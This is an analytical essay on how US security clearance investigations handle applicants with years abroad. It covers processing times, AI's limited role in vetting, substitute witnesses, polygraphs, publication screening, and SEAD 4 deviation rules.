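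Investigators can also stop waiting and send the file on without the missing item. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) did this when it took over most of the Defense Department's investigations in 2005, as Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, reported in *DOD Personnel Clearances* (2006). OPM was still building up a staff abroad to work on overseas leads, and it warned that meeting the full demand would take time. Meanwhile, it had been forwarding "closed pending" cases, which it had closed without some of the required information. Some of the department's adjudicators had begun to refuse them.

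Other adjudicators were less strict. GAO later examined 50 investigative reports for initial clearances, and FEDweek reported that 47 lacked required documents. Adjudicators had granted clearances to contractors whose reports contained unresolved questions about unexplained wealth and possible foreign influence. The audit wasn't limited to people who had lived abroad, but it is a warning against closing files early just to reduce delays.

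Waiting for a foreign record makes sense only if it might arrive. If a police force usually replies after four months, a file sent on after three will lack a record that one more month could have supplied. If a university's records burned in a civil war, waiting a year only delays the case. The decision is harder when an office hasn't replied, because the investigator can't tell whether it ever will. DCSA doesn't appear to have published how long its investigators wait before they give up.

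### Processing times in 2026

Official figures are easy to misread because they measure different things. The table combines figures from the Performance Accountability Council with figures for contractors' employees that ClearanceJobs reported around September 2026.

| What the figure measures | Cases counted | Top Secret or high-risk | Secret or moderate-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary decision to let someone start work, April–June 2026 | Agencies that reported | 24 days | 11 days |
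| DCSA investigation, April–June 2026 | All | 82 days | 57 days |
| DCSA investigation, contractors | All | 97 days | 59 days |
| Whole process, January–March 2026 | Fastest 90 percent | 148 days | 85 days |
| Whole process, contractors | All | 243 days | 197 days |

ClearanceJobs divides the 243 days for a contractor employee's Top Secret clearance into 20 days to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to adjudicate. An applicant who has spent years abroad may have to wait for investigators to follow overseas leads, and then for an adjudicator to work out what the missing answers mean.

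Investigations have become faster. The Performance Accountability Council reports that the average high-risk investigation took 108 days from January to March 2026 and 82 days in the next three months. The council's averages for all cases and for the fastest 90 percent imply that the average for the slowest tenth also fell, from about nine months to about seven. Some people in this group have surely lived abroad, but others are there because of debts, criminal records or badly completed forms.

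The backlog of unfinished cases has also shrunk, from a peak of 725,000 in April 2018, the year before DCSA took over the government's background checks, to just over 290,000 in September 2024 and about 100,000 in January 2026, according to ClearanceJobs' *DCSA’s Identity Crisis, Congressional Scrutiny, and GAO’s Stark Warnings* (2026). It has since grown to about 121,000 for April to June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's main report, or over 152,000, according to the council's supplemental figures for the same quarter. The council attributes the growth to new requests from the military and other agencies, and to a rise from 9,000 to 27,000 in cases that began with an alert about someone already cleared. The two totals would nearly match if only the larger one included those 27,000 cases, but the council doesn't explain the difference.

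When the backlog shrinks, investigators start every applicant's case sooner. A smaller backlog does much less to speed up overseas leads, because DCSA can't make a court clerk in Manila, for example, respond faster by hiring more investigators in the United States.

None of these figures separates applicants who have lived abroad from those who haven't, and DCSA, GAO and the Performance Accountability Council do not appear to have published this breakdown. The closest thing to official evidence is an FAQ that was on the State Department's website in early 2021. It listed "coverage of extensive overseas activities" among the most common causes of delay, along with incomplete forms and poor fingerprints, but gave no number of days. This is good evidence that foreign residence slows cases down, but any typical delay quoted in weeks or months is a guess or based on private experience.

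ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) reports that many candidates wait six months to a year, or longer for Top Secret, once polygraph backlogs and complicated cases are taken into account. This is a rough upper range, and it covers complicated cases of every kind.

Published figures for investigations in general also differ. The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) for January to March gives an average of 57 days "by the end of the quarter" for the fastest 90 percent of Top Secret investigations. The council's next report gives 90 days for the same quarter. The first figure may cover only the quarter's last weeks.

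The GAO has found the government's data on clearance times too unreliable for proper oversight. It checked 42 statistics and found 36 inaccurate, according to *DCSA Processing Times*, a guide on the blog of a job site for cleared workers. State's inspector general also found unreliable records in 2017. The office that ran State's investigations had been reporting blanket estimates instead of actual times, and the inspector general could not determine how long clearances took. Measuring the delay from foreign residence will require agencies to record dates properly and note which cases had overseas leads.

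The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80 percent of people in vetting can start work before the final decision. Agencies let them begin based on a form that shows no problems, fingerprints and a few checks that tend to turn up problems quickly. Permission to start work doesn't necessarily include access to classified information. It may also be less useful to someone who has just returned from abroad. American databases will contain very little about that person's recent life, so an agency could reasonably decide to wait.

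### What AI can speed up

*AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Mark Nehmer, who works on analytics and innovation at DCSA, told a conference in June 2026 that AI could cut parts of the vetting process from months to hours. The headline is broader than Nehmer's claim, as he described using AI for "little tiny decisions", which a person would then review along with the evidence behind them. He did not name the tools.

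He may also have been thinking mainly of companies. DCSA vets companies that want classified contracts, as well as individuals, and Nehmer said that changes in military purchasing would lead to about 43,000 clearance requests a year. That can't be the total for individuals, because the agency carried out about 569,000 Secret and Top Secret investigations of individuals in fiscal year 2025. In its 2026 plan, DCSA also sets a goal of vetting most companies within 14 days.

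AI can speed up much of the work on individual applicants. It can flag a gap in an applicant's history, such as four missing months in 2021, before the form is submitted. Each rejected application adds an average of 12.5 days. AI can also compare addresses across hundreds of pages, summarize interviews and prepare files for adjudicators. Adjudication is the longest stage for contractors, so it offers a lot of room to save time. DCSA already runs an automated service that decides simpler cases for 39 agencies, and the Performance Accountability Council credits it with letting people start work weeks sooner. A file with several unanswered overseas leads is unlikely to qualify for that service.

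The fieldwork is harder to speed up. DCSA says its investigators interview relatives and friends, collect records from local courthouses and verify employment. Software can schedule an interview and write it up, but the person being interviewed still has to find time to talk, and a clerk still has to fetch any court records kept on paper.

AI helps most with foreign information that is already openly available. It can find out that a dissolved Korean company is now part of a larger one, which may have kept the personnel files. It can read a diploma in Ukrainian and draft a letter in Portuguese to a registrar. Where a country publishes court judgments or has an online service for confirming degrees, AI can run searches that few American investigators could have run. Some leads that investigators would once have abandoned may now be worth pursuing.

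The main causes of missing foreign coverage are legal and political, and AI does not remove them. It can't give an investigator permission to see a closed police register, and it doesn't change French privacy law. A request to a Russian official still reveals the applicant's name, however well it is translated. Even a search of a public website can leave a trace that its owner might notice.

DCSA has worked with students on a system that flags items such as specific foreign affiliations or sensitive corporate roles. The system may help investigators spot current ties to another country, but it doesn't confirm where an applicant lived in past years. Experts also warn that AI may misinterpret research partnerships and so hide real espionage, unless people make the final judgment (Sternstein, 2026, *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties*).

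If AI speeds up everything except overseas leads, applicants with years abroad will fall further behind the rest. Contractors wait an average of 243 days for a Top Secret clearance. An otherwise identical case in which a foreign registrar needs 150 days to reply would take 296 days, about a fifth longer. If AI cut a domestic investigation to 30 days, and the start of the case and the adjudication to one day each, the ordinary applicant would wait 32 days and the applicant with the foreign registrar would wait 152, nearly five times as long.

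## Who and what can vouch for the years abroad

Friends play a small part in most investigations. Jones, in *What Investigators Actually Ask Your SF-86 References*, cites a DCSA estimate that employers return about 2,022,000 of the agency's written inquiries a year, while friends and other personal associates return about 57,000. Every applicant names three such associates, so Jones infers that most of them never receive the form. Investigators also interview references in person, especially in Top Secret cases, so the mailed forms understate what friends contribute. Still, investigations rely heavily on employers and institutions, and when those are in another country and don't answer, individual people have to vouch for the applicant instead.

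One good witness can help with several missing checks. A former flatmate from Seoul can say where the applicant lived, whether he had a job, how much he drank and whether he paid his share of the rent. A foreign court's records would be better evidence about crime, but they don't cover these other subjects.

The form that DCSA sends to an applicant's associates has nine items. Associates report how long they have known the applicant, how often they meet and when they last met, before answering questions about honesty, crime, money, alcohol or drugs. Praise from someone who has met the applicant twice is weak evidence, and associates can state on the form that they don't know the applicant well enough to answer.

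### Why people raised abroad have fewer usable references

On the SF-86, applicants list three people who know them well, preferably live in the United States, and together cover the last seven years. Jones explains that the years these people have known the applicant must span that period, not just add up to seven. Three friends who all met the applicant two years ago, for example, cover only those two years. An applicant who immigrated five years ago may have a dozen close American friends but nobody in the country who can describe the first two of the seven years.

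Citizenship narrows the choice further. *Can I List Foreign Nationals as SF-86 References?* (2022), from the trade site ClearanceJobs, advises applicants not to risk listing foreign nationals and to think harder about which Americans they know, though it notes that this is more complicated for people who have lived abroad during the period. The form itself states a preference about where references live but does not require them to be citizens.

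The form's instructions can also keep an applicant from listing a close friend from abroad as a reference. DCSA's *Common SF-86 Errors and Mistakes* (2025) tells applicants to report close foreign friends from the last seven years as foreign contacts, even if those friends have since become US citizens. It also says that nobody listed elsewhere on the form should appear among the people who know the applicant well. Read literally, this means that an applicant whose best friend from Prague became an American last year must report him as a foreign contact and so can't list him as a reference.

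The 1997 standard for Top Secret, still in the eCFR as *Attachment B to Subpart B of Part 147*, lets investigators interview anyone able to provide information, including a friend from the applicant's years abroad. That friend is a witness to the applicant's past, and he may also be a present tie to another country. A close friendship with him could raise a question about foreign influence. This wouldn't make his account of those years any less true, but the question would remain even if his account were truthful.

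Relatives are often the only people in the United States who knew an immigrant as a young adult, but applicants can't list them as references or verifiers. *Can You List a Relative as an SF-86 Reference or Verifier?* explains that the form excludes relatives because they are too close to the applicant to be independent. An investigator may still interview a brother in Chicago, but can't count on him to volunteer that the applicant left Manila owing money.

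All this pushes investigators toward listed references, the people the applicant has chosen. The 1987 Defense Department rules in the Code of Federal Regulations were meant to prevent this. For the most thorough investigation, investigators had to interview three developed references, people they had found themselves. They were to use listed references only when they had no developed ones, needed help finding some, or had to verify something specific, such as a period of unemployment. The 1997 standard is looser, even though an applicant who gambles can easily list friends who have never seen him gamble.

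### Judging a substitute

When an investigator cannot reach the usual sources, several others can be tried. To judge how much each is worth, it helps to ask whether the source is independent of the applicant, whether the source observed the conduct in question, and whether a hostile intelligence service could have prepared the evidence. The table gives rough answers.

| Substitute | Independent of the applicant? | Observed the conduct? | Could a hostile service prepare it? |
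|---|---|---|---|
| American, now home, who knew the applicant abroad | Fairly, and more so if the investigator found them | Yes, for the period they shared | With difficulty |
| Fellow emigrant now in the US | The same | Yes, often for longer | Possibly, through relatives at home |
| Friend in the US who kept in touch | Only partly | Seldom; mostly heard about it | Yes, through what the applicant told them |
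| Source abroad, by phone or video | Depends on the source | Yes | More easily than a witness in the US |
| Longer interview of the applicant | No | Yes, but with a stake in the answer | Yes, by rehearsal |
| Polygraph | No, it tests the applicant | No | Yes, by training |
| Papers and code | Partly | Only the work | Seldom needs to |

References are good at revealing drinking, debts and dishonesty, but even good references will not see through someone trained to look ordinary. In 2010 the FBI arrested ten Russian agents, several of whom had lived for years under false names among American neighbors. Those neighbors were independent and had seen plenty of them, but suspected nothing.

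### Witnesses who have moved to the United States

The 1987 rules already included the best of these substitutes. If an applicant had spent more than 90 days abroad privately, investigators had to try to "develop sources, generally in the U.S., who knew the individual overseas". They were to ask these sources about the applicant's work, study or residence abroad and, separately, about any lasting foreign connections that had come out of it.

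Applicants can help investigators find people who knew them abroad. Henderson, in ClearanceJobs, recommends that applicants keep or renew contact with Americans they met abroad who have since come home. He suggests using the form's optional comment fields to give each person's full contact details and say when, how often and in what setting they met, with former colleagues listed under employment, for instance, and old roommates under residences. DCSA's guide warns applicants not to use comment fields for extra jobs, homes or relationships, so they should attach these names to a job or home they have already entered properly. They can also bring a list of these contacts to their interview.

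Mark, the invented applicant, worked abroad until December 2023 and applies in December 2026. His references must cover four years abroad, starting in December 2019. Suppose an American colleague worked beside him until she moved to Denver in June 2021, and an American flatmate, now in Texas, lived with him from January 2021 to December 2022. Together they cover three of the four years, and they know him from both work and home. The colleague can also name others from the office who have since moved to the United States. Any whom Mark didn't list count as developed references. One reachable witness can therefore lead investigators to others, which usually fails when everyone is abroad.

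Nobody in this example covers 2023. Henderson suggests that friends and relatives in the United States who stayed in close contact can help "in a pinch". Suppose a friend in Oregon phoned Mark every two weeks and visited him for a week that summer. She can confirm that he was living there and seemed well, and she saw his flat. Almost everything else she knows came from Mark, but her account is still useful because he told her at the time, long before he was thinking about a clearance, and old dated messages may support it. If the investigator finds nothing better, the adjudicator must decide whether the gap matters.

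Mark is lucky to have spent his years abroad in a place with other Americans. Lena, who grew up in the same city, is more likely to depend on fellow emigrants. The number an investigator can find varies by country and period. Of about 100 AI scholars of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 percent were still in the United States in 2025, according to Carnegie Endowment figures that Sternstein cites. Someone who studied with them in Beijing probably has former classmates in California. But the share of China-educated authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, who were still in China rose from about 30 percent in 2019 to 68 percent in 2025. Applicants who leave China now will have fewer former classmates in the United States who can vouch for them.

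Fellow emigrants often know far more about an applicant's years abroad than an American who spent a year in the country. They may also have parents there, which could let that country's government pressure them. Ignoring them all would be foolish, but this risk is a reason for an investigator to find two who don't know each other and compare their accounts.

### Interviews by phone and video

If a witness can't meet the investigator in person, the investigator may interview them by call instead. One ClearanceJobs article reports that these remote interviews are becoming more common and that CACI, a large investigative contractor, is hiring for a virtual interview center in Tampa. But Henderson, writing on the same site, says they continue on a more limited scale than in the recent past. Neither gives figures, and both are mostly about calls within the United States. Calls to references abroad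 still seem to be rare.

Not seeing the source's face and posture, the usual complaint about phone interviews, is probably a smaller loss than it sounds, because people are poor at spotting lies from demeanor. Losing rapport may matter more. A neighbor who has made the investigator coffee is more likely to mention the shouting she used to hear through the wall.

Trust is also harder to establish by phone. Some investigators complain that sources already refuse to talk because they suspect a scam, and a retired professor in Kraków has even less reason to believe a caller who says he works for the American government. DCSA lets people verify an investigator's identity, which helps. The investigator also has trouble knowing who is on the line, since AI can now imitate voices and faces well. Calling the professor through his university's switchboard is safer than calling a mobile number the applicant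 supplied.

Investigators can promise a nervous source confidentiality, and Jones notes that they may offer it without being asked if they think they need to. If the source is a woman in Minsk, the promise keeps investigators from naming her to the applicant, but it doesn't stop her government from listening to the call.

### The applicant's own account and the polygraph

Under the 1997 standard, investigators can take sworn statements from a Top Secret applicant and interview the applicant more than once to collect relevant information or resolve significant inconsistencies. For someone with ten undocumented years abroad, a second or third interview is cheap and needs no permission from a foreign government.

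A longer interview with the applicant can give investigators more details to check, but it adds no coverage by itself, because coverage has to come from someone else. If an applicant recalls that her office moved across Nairobi in 2018 and that a colleague named Peter later took a job in Atlanta, the investigator can look up the move and call Peter. Invented stories also tend to become harder to keep straight as the details accumulate. However, someone coached by an intelligence service will have rehearsed the details, and an honest applicant may have forgotten the name of her street.

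The polygraph, which only some agencies use, records physical reactions, such as breathing and sweating, while the applicant answers questions. It can't confirm that she earned a degree or lived in Kyiv in 2016. At best it tests whether she is hiding something. Examiners also value it because, under questioning, some people confess things they left off the form.

A polygraph's errors are a serious problem when few of the people taking it are guilty. In 2003 the National Research Council, part of the US national academies, considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees that included ten spies. A polygraph set to catch eight of the spies would also wrongly flag about 1,600 innocent people, so only about one in 200 of those who failed would be a spy. Someone who passed would have roughly a 1 in 4,200 chance of being a spy, down from 1 in 1,000. That is some reassurance, but the example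 assumed a more accurate test than the council thought realistic for screening.

It also left out training in how to beat the test. Ana Montes, a Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who spied for Cuba, passed a polygraph in 1994 after the Cubans had taught her how. A polygraph would matter most for applicants sent by a foreign intelligence service, who are also the most likely to have practiced. An agency that already uses polygraphs can reasonably ask about the years abroad during the test, but a pass doesn't replace the account of someone who knew the applicant there.

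### Papers, co-authors and code

Researchers often have a dated public record of their work that other applicants lack. A machine-learning researcher who spent five years in Beijing may have published fifteen papers there, each listing her university and her co-authors, and contributed code to projects that anyone can inspect. An investigator can read all this without asking a foreign government for anything.

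Her record of papers and code is fairly good evidence of where she worked. Journals generally print whatever affiliation an author supplies, so the affiliation is her own claim, but her colleagues would have noticed a false one. Several papers over several years, with co-authors from the same laboratory, are hard to explain unless she was there. Code is a little weaker as evidence of dates, because the widely used program Git lets developers set the date on their own changes. Replies from other developers and the hosting site's logs are better evidence of dates.

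COGR, an association of research universities, warns that because publication is slow, the affiliation listed on a paper may not be the one the author had when doing the research. A paper from 2022 might describe work from 2020, so an investigator who dates a job by its papers could be off by a year or two. A gap in publications doesn't mean much either. Many people in companies publish nothing for years because their employers won't let them.

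Publications contain almost nothing about the things that worry an adjudicator most. A researcher can write excellent papers while hiding debts or drinking heavily. An intelligence service that wanted to use her wouldn't need to fake her publications, since the most useful recruit is a scientist with a real career. A paper's acknowledgements may name a foreign government scholarship, which is worth following up because it bears on her ties to another country, but it doesn't show how she behaved abroad.

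The list of co-authors is probably the most useful part. An investigator can find those who now live in the United States and interview some whom the applicant never mentioned. These would be developed references, found without anyone's help. Some co-authors will be no use. As COGR also notes, a shared paper doesn't prove that its authors collaborated in any meaningful way, and two people on a paper with eighty authors may never have met. The investigator has to ask how well the co-author and the applicant knew each other, which is also a question on DCSA's form.

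### Screening researchers by their publications

Universities and funding agencies already use publication data to look for foreign ties. The largest recent study is *Research Security in U.S. Federally Funded Science* by Xueying Han, which the research technology company Digital Science released in October 2026. Han examined more than 3 million publications from 2016 to 2025 that acknowledged US federal support, covering about 1.9 million researchers with stated American affiliations. She compared the affiliations with lists of restricted entities, organizations that the United States or its allies have marked as security concerns.

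Only 2 percent of researchers held an American and a restricted affiliation in the same year, and the share of papers with a restricted affiliation fell by 30 percent from 2018 to 2025. Han worries most about short stays. Among researchers with both affiliations, 48.2 percent had held the American one for two years or less. This group appears to be the 14,549 short-term researchers the study counts. If so, about 30,200 people had both affiliations, or 1.6 percent of the total. While these researchers are in the United States, their papers usually name only the host university, so a check of their current affiliation can miss where they came from.

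The 48.2 percent may be too high. A study that ends in 2025 can't show more than two years for someone who arrived in 2024, even if that person stays for thirty. Similarly, it can miss the earlier years of people who left soon after it began. Unless Han corrected for this, some of the stays counted as short are actually longer. Digital Science also sells a research-security screening product built on the same database, so it has a commercial interest in her advice that institutions screen all researchers consistently. To her credit, she doesn't call for cutting off collaboration, and she wants stricter checks, including cooling-off periods, only where the research and the institution's tolerance for risk warrant them.

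Her study measures how often such affiliations occur. It doesn't show how many of these researchers did anything wrong, wasn't designed to test whether publication data can identify them, and doesn't address missing coverage. A match with a restricted laboratory is a reason to ask about foreign influence, but a clean publication record reveals nothing about the researcher's private life abroad.

Matches can also be wrong. Sternstein describes errors in a 2025 report by the House Select Committee on China, which relied partly on AI tools to look for Pentagon-funded research with Chinese partners. The report named a state-backed laboratory in Wuhan as the sponsor of nine essays, but the laboratory had supported only one, which had no American authors or federal funding. The report also treated a paper by an author with Chinese military links as Pentagon-funded because it cited Pentagon-funded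 work. Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities told Sternstein that investigators in the China Initiative, a Justice Department program from the first Trump administration, had made similar mistakes by hand. They mistook old ties for current ones and took co-authorship as proof of direct contact.

Even correct matches can produce many harmless cases. Michael Shannon, who works for a company that sells research-security assessments, estimates in Physics Today's *US research enterprise seeks to retain leadership while upping security* that 95 percent of US-funded researchers have international connections and that 75 to 80 percent of those researchers have failed to report something. He considers only 3 to 5 percent of the omissions deliberate. If he is right, a tool that caught every omission would flag between 19 and 32 unintentional ones for each deliberate one.

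David Cattler, who ran DCSA until September 2025, still thinks automation is worthwhile because it helps analysts find the important cases among many duplicate alerts. Jeffrey Stoff, a former intelligence analyst, would limit it to laborious tasks such as comparing disclosed organizations with blacklists, and have people check the results. For a clearance investigation, Stoff's approach seems safer. The investigator can use a match to decide what to ask the applicant and which co-author to call, and a mistaken match then wastes only an hour of someone's time.

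Nobody knows whether these mistakes affect some groups more than others. GAO's *Research Security* (2026) found that no agency had assessed the potential for discrimination in its research-security process, despite concerns that such efforts unfairly target scientists of Chinese or Asian descent. The Pentagon told Sternstein that it does not disclose the criteria or weights it uses to assess threats. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an innocent researcher born in Wuhan is more likely to trigger an alert than an innocent researcher born in Ohio with the same co-authors.

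## When missing information prevents a clearance

Investigators may still lack information about part of an applicant's life abroad after trying every record and witness they can reach. The adjudicator can then ask for more investigation or refuse the clearance. The agency can also grant the clearance and record that the investigation fell short, which officials call a deviation.

### The deviation rule

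An appendix to the 2017 adjudicative guidelines, Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), defines deviations. An agency needs a deviation to clear someone whose investigation has a "significant gap". One kind of gap is a "complete lack of coverage" that lasts at least six months and falls within the last five years that investigators had to cover. The other is the total absence of a relevant component of the investigation, such as the employment checks, the financial review or the applicant interview.

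The word "complete" makes the six-month test easier to pass. Suppose an American worked in Lyon throughout 2024, and investigators got no police record, credit report or interview with a neighbor. If her employer's personnel office confirms by letter that she worked in its office all year, investigators have some coverage of every month. On a natural reading, the agency can then clear her without a deviation, though the adjudicator may still think the letter alone is too little evidence.

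The test for missing components is just as literal. Johnson (2007), in *Reciprocal Recognition of Existing Personnel Security Clearances*, a White House budget office memo, explained that an investigation with no local police checks would need a deviation, but one with checks in only some of the places where the applicant had lived would not. The Security Executive Agent has since replaced Johnson's definitions but kept the phrase "in its entirety", so his example probably still holds.

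Applicants who never left the country can also need a deviation. Henderson, the retired investigator, writes in ClearanceJobs that this can happen when a natural disaster has destroyed a recent employer, neighborhood or school. Johnson's reasoning, though, implies that these applicants should need a deviation only when investigators have no other employer, neighborhood or school to check.

The rule can produce odd results for Lena and Mark, the two invented applicants. Lena has lived in the United States since January 2019, so she has spent all of the last five years there. But her only degree is foreign, and if the university doesn't answer, investigators will have confirmed none of her education. Education probably counts as a component, since it is one of the checks in the 1997 standards, so the agency would need a deviation to clear her. It would not need one if she had also earned a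 master's degree in Ohio.

Mark has the same problem with his degree, and he was also abroad for two of the most recent five years. An American flatmate covers the first year, but for 2023 he has only the friend in Oregon. If the adjudicator accepts her account as coverage, Mark has no gap of six months. If not, he has a gap of about eleven months, which a short confirmation from his old employer would close.

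The same appendix has separate exceptions for applicants with derogatory information in their records. An agency may grant a waiver to an applicant with a problem that would normally disqualify them, but only if the benefit clearly outweighs the security concern. It may also grant a clearance with a condition, such as closer monitoring, when the applicant has only partly resolved a problem. The definition of a deviation mentions no derogatory information and has no balancing test. The government's rules therefore treat a year that investigators could not check differently from a year in which the applicant did something wrong.

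### Who can grant a deviation

Johnson's memo left the decision to the head of the agency or someone the head appointed, with separate procedures for SCI. The current directive leaves the final decision to the agency that adjudicates the case, without naming an official. The U.S. Code also lets the Director of National Intelligence, as Security Executive Agent, grant exceptions to investigative requirements, so in principle the Director could relax a requirement for many applicants at once.

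Applicants can't demand a deviation, because the directive gives them no rights they can enforce against the government. In practice, an agency has to want a person enough to take a risk that it could avoid by hiring someone else. When the directive came out, ClearanceJobs (2017) pointed out that every agency could now make exceptions for people who were critical to their employer and would otherwise be refused. The article was about conditions and waivers, but an agency considering a deviation probably also looks at how critical the person is. Nobody seems to have published how many deviations agencies grant.

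A deviation can cause trouble when the person later changes jobs. Agencies must normally accept each other's clearance decisions within five business days. But under the Security Executive Agent's *Reciprocity of Background Investigations and National Security Adjudications* (2018), an agency doesn't have to accept a clearance if the most recent decision carries an exception, though it may still do so after assessing the risk itself. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Checklist of Exceptions* also lists deviations as a permitted reason to ask for a new questionnaire or order new checks when someone needs access to a highly sensitive program, such as SCI.

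Agencies must honor a current clearance for visits, meetings and exchanges of information, even if it carries an exception. An analyst with a deviation at the State Department could attend a classified meeting at the Energy Department, but the Energy Department could re-examine her case if she wanted to work there.

It's unclear how long a deviation stays with someone. The 2018 directive refers to the most recent decision, so once the gap was more than five years old, a new investigation could lead to a decision without an exception. But continuous vetting, which has largely replaced reinvestigations, doesn't fill in a missing year, so people may now keep a deviation for longer than before.

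### Applicants under 23

The rules are easier on young applicants because investigators cover fewer years, but this helps only those whose time abroad came before the period covered. Henderson applies the shorter periods in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exception to periods of coverage* (1998) to the five years in the deviation rule. Investigators cover only the last two years for applicants under 20, and go back to the eighteenth birthday for those between 20 and 23. The full five years apply from age 23.

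A woman and a man who both apply at 21 each have to account for the three years since turning 18. She moved from Warsaw to Chicago at 17 and spent those years in the United States, while he left Chicago for Warsaw at 18 and spent them in Poland before coming home to apply.

### A year abroad, the Peace Corps and Oxford

A four-month semester abroad is too short to require a deviation. An academic year of nine or ten months is long enough to require one, but most students who go through an American college's program should have little trouble. The college has a record of their courses, its staff may have visited, and the other Americans on the program have come home too. One classmate who shared a flat with the applicant in Florence can provide information about the whole year. A student who enrolled alone at an Italian university has to work harder to find such a person.

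A trip home for Christmas might split the year into two gaps of less than six months. The directive leaves open whether two weeks at home are enough. An adjudicator would probably be unimpressed by the argument, since she could learn nothing about the rest of the year from a two-week visit.

Henderson also names two-year Peace Corps assignments as a common reason for needing a deviation. The Peace Corps is a US government program that sends volunteers to work in other countries, often in places where an investigator would have great difficulty finding anyone. No investigator will ever interview the neighbors of a volunteer in a Zambian village, but the Peace Corps has her service file, and other volunteers who knew her now live in the United States. With these sources, investigators should usually be able to avoid a complete gap, even if the other volunteers saw her only a few times a year.

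The U.S. Code's *Security investigations* section requires the government to investigate everyone "employed or assigned to duties" under the Peace Corps law, but it doesn't mention volunteers by name. Even if investigators checked a volunteer before she left, that check wouldn't cover her two years abroad.

Henderson's Oxford clients, the native-born Americans who wanted jobs in AI policy or safety, are a much harder case. Most had recently returned home or were still in Britain when they contacted him, and none of them knew that their time abroad could by itself keep them from getting a clearance. Henderson doubts that any agency would grant a deviation when coverage is completely missing for most of the past five years.

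Henderson is probably right about what an agency would do with such a gap, but the applicant may be able to fill part of it. Oxford can confirm a degree and the dates of study. It also takes many American students, including 32 new Rhodes Scholars a year, so a graduate who spent four years there has very likely met some who are now back in the United States. If two or three of them can describe the applicant's life during most of that time, the agency may not need a deviation. Henderson advises applicants to name such people, so his pessimism seems to be about clients who have nobody to name.

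If nobody can verify any of an applicant's time abroad, the gap within the last five years shrinks by one month for each month at home, and it falls below six months only after about four and a half years. Being young doesn't help, because a student who left for Oxford at 18 and applies at 22 has to account for the time since his eighteenth birthday, which he spent in Oxford.

### Why missing information is not bad information

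The Oxford graduate with nobody to name may have lived a blameless life. The following example uses invented figures to show how a failed or weak search affects the chance that he has a disqualifying record. Suppose that 1 applicant in 1,000 has such a record and that the searches never flag an innocent person. Among 100,000 applicants, 100 then have a record. The table gives the results of a weak search and a strong one.

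| Share of disqualifying records the search finds | Records missed | Applicants with no record found | Chance that one of them has a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (nobody can search) | 100 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 percent | 90 | 99,990 | About 1 in 1,100 |
| 80 percent | 20 | 99,920 | About 1 in 5,000 |

If a share p of applicants have a record and the search finds a share d of those records, the chance that an applicant with a clean result has a record is p(1 − d) / (1 − pd). This chance falls as the search improves and is never higher than p. A clean result from a weak search lowers it only slightly, which is too little to reassure the adjudicator but is not evidence against the applicant.

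This reasoning assumes that the search is weak for reasons unrelated to what the applicant has done. But an applicant hiding a conviction might claim to have spent the year in a country whose police never answer letters. If people with a record were twice as likely as others to have a past that investigators couldn't search, the chance that an applicant with such a past has a record would rise to about 1 in 500. The adjudicator therefore needs to know why the information is missing. If it is missing because the applicant grew up in Damascus, where the archives are closed, the reason is unrelated to the applicant's conduct.

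Several weak checks can together be worth nearly as much as a strong one. Suppose 1 in 1,000 applicants has a disqualifying record, and three checks each find 40 percent of such records and miss the rest independently. An applicant who passes all three then has about a 1 in 4,600 chance of having such a record. A police certificate, a former flatmate and an old supervisor might together do this well. They would do much worse if all three were likely to miss the same thing, such as a conviction in a sealed file that the applicant had told nobody about.

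### Why the applicant may still lose

An agency can refuse a clearance without believing that the applicant has done anything wrong. Adjudicators must resolve doubt in favor of national security, and a 1 in 1,100 chance that the applicant has a disqualifying record may be too much doubt. Suppose an agency accepts a chance of no more than 1 in 2,000, a figure that is also invented because agencies don't publish one. A clean result would meet that limit only if the search could find at least about half of all disqualifying records. The agency would therefore refuse both the applicant who passed the weak search and the applicant whose records nobody could search.

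That policy would turn away 99,900 people with no disqualifying record to stop 90 who had one. It could still make sense for the agency if it had plenty of other qualified applicants and one bad choice could do enormous damage, but it makes much less sense when few people can do the job.

The legal procedure also puts the burden on the applicant. In *ISCR Case No. 25-01240*, administrative judge Mark Harvey (2026) describes the procedure for employees of defense contractors. The government must first present "substantial evidence" of something disqualifying, which can be less than is needed to show that it is more likely true than not. The applicant must then rebut, explain or mitigate it, and bears the ultimate burden of showing that access is clearly consistent with the national interest. Harvey quotes the Supreme Court's statement in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that clearance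 decisions should "err, if they must, on the side of denials".

This procedure is poorly suited to missing information. The thirteen adjudicative guidelines list many disqualifying conditions, from unpaid taxes to pathological gambling, but they don't include a past that nobody can check. If an applicant's only problem were four years in Laos that investigators couldn't verify, the Defense Department would struggle to write a statement of reasons against him.

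Missing information probably prevents a clearance before any hearing, when an adjudicator can't find enough in the file to support a favorable decision. The adjudicator may ask for more checks, and the agency may decide against a deviation. Meanwhile, the employer may give the job to someone else, and without a sponsor the case ends. The applicant may then never receive a list of allegations to answer or get a hearing where a former flatmate could speak for him.

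Under the 2018 directive, a person whom an agency formally refuses should normally remain ineligible for at least a year. Someone who has just come home from abroad may therefore do better to find witnesses before applying than to apply at once.

### Present ties to another country

An applicant whose past is fully documented can still be denied a clearance because of foreign influence or foreign preference. Under the guideline on foreign influence, contact with a relative or friend abroad counts against the applicant if it creates a "heightened risk" that someone could exploit, persuade or pressure the applicant. Adjudicators consider which country is involved and whether it is known to target Americans to obtain secrets. They also look at property and business interests abroad, and at anyone who shares the applicant's home. They can count it in the applicant's favor that the contact is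 casual and infrequent, or that the applicant has such "deep and longstanding relationships and loyalties" in the United States that he can be expected to put American interests first.

Foreign preference concerns the applicant's own acts. A second citizenship doesn't disqualify anyone by itself. Applicants get into difficulty when, for example, they hide a foreign passport, fail to use their American one to enter or leave the United States, or take a job with a foreign government. Adjudicators may discount rights and duties of foreign citizenship that a person exercised before becoming an American, so a naturalized citizen who did compulsory military service in South Korea at twenty has a good answer if asked about it.

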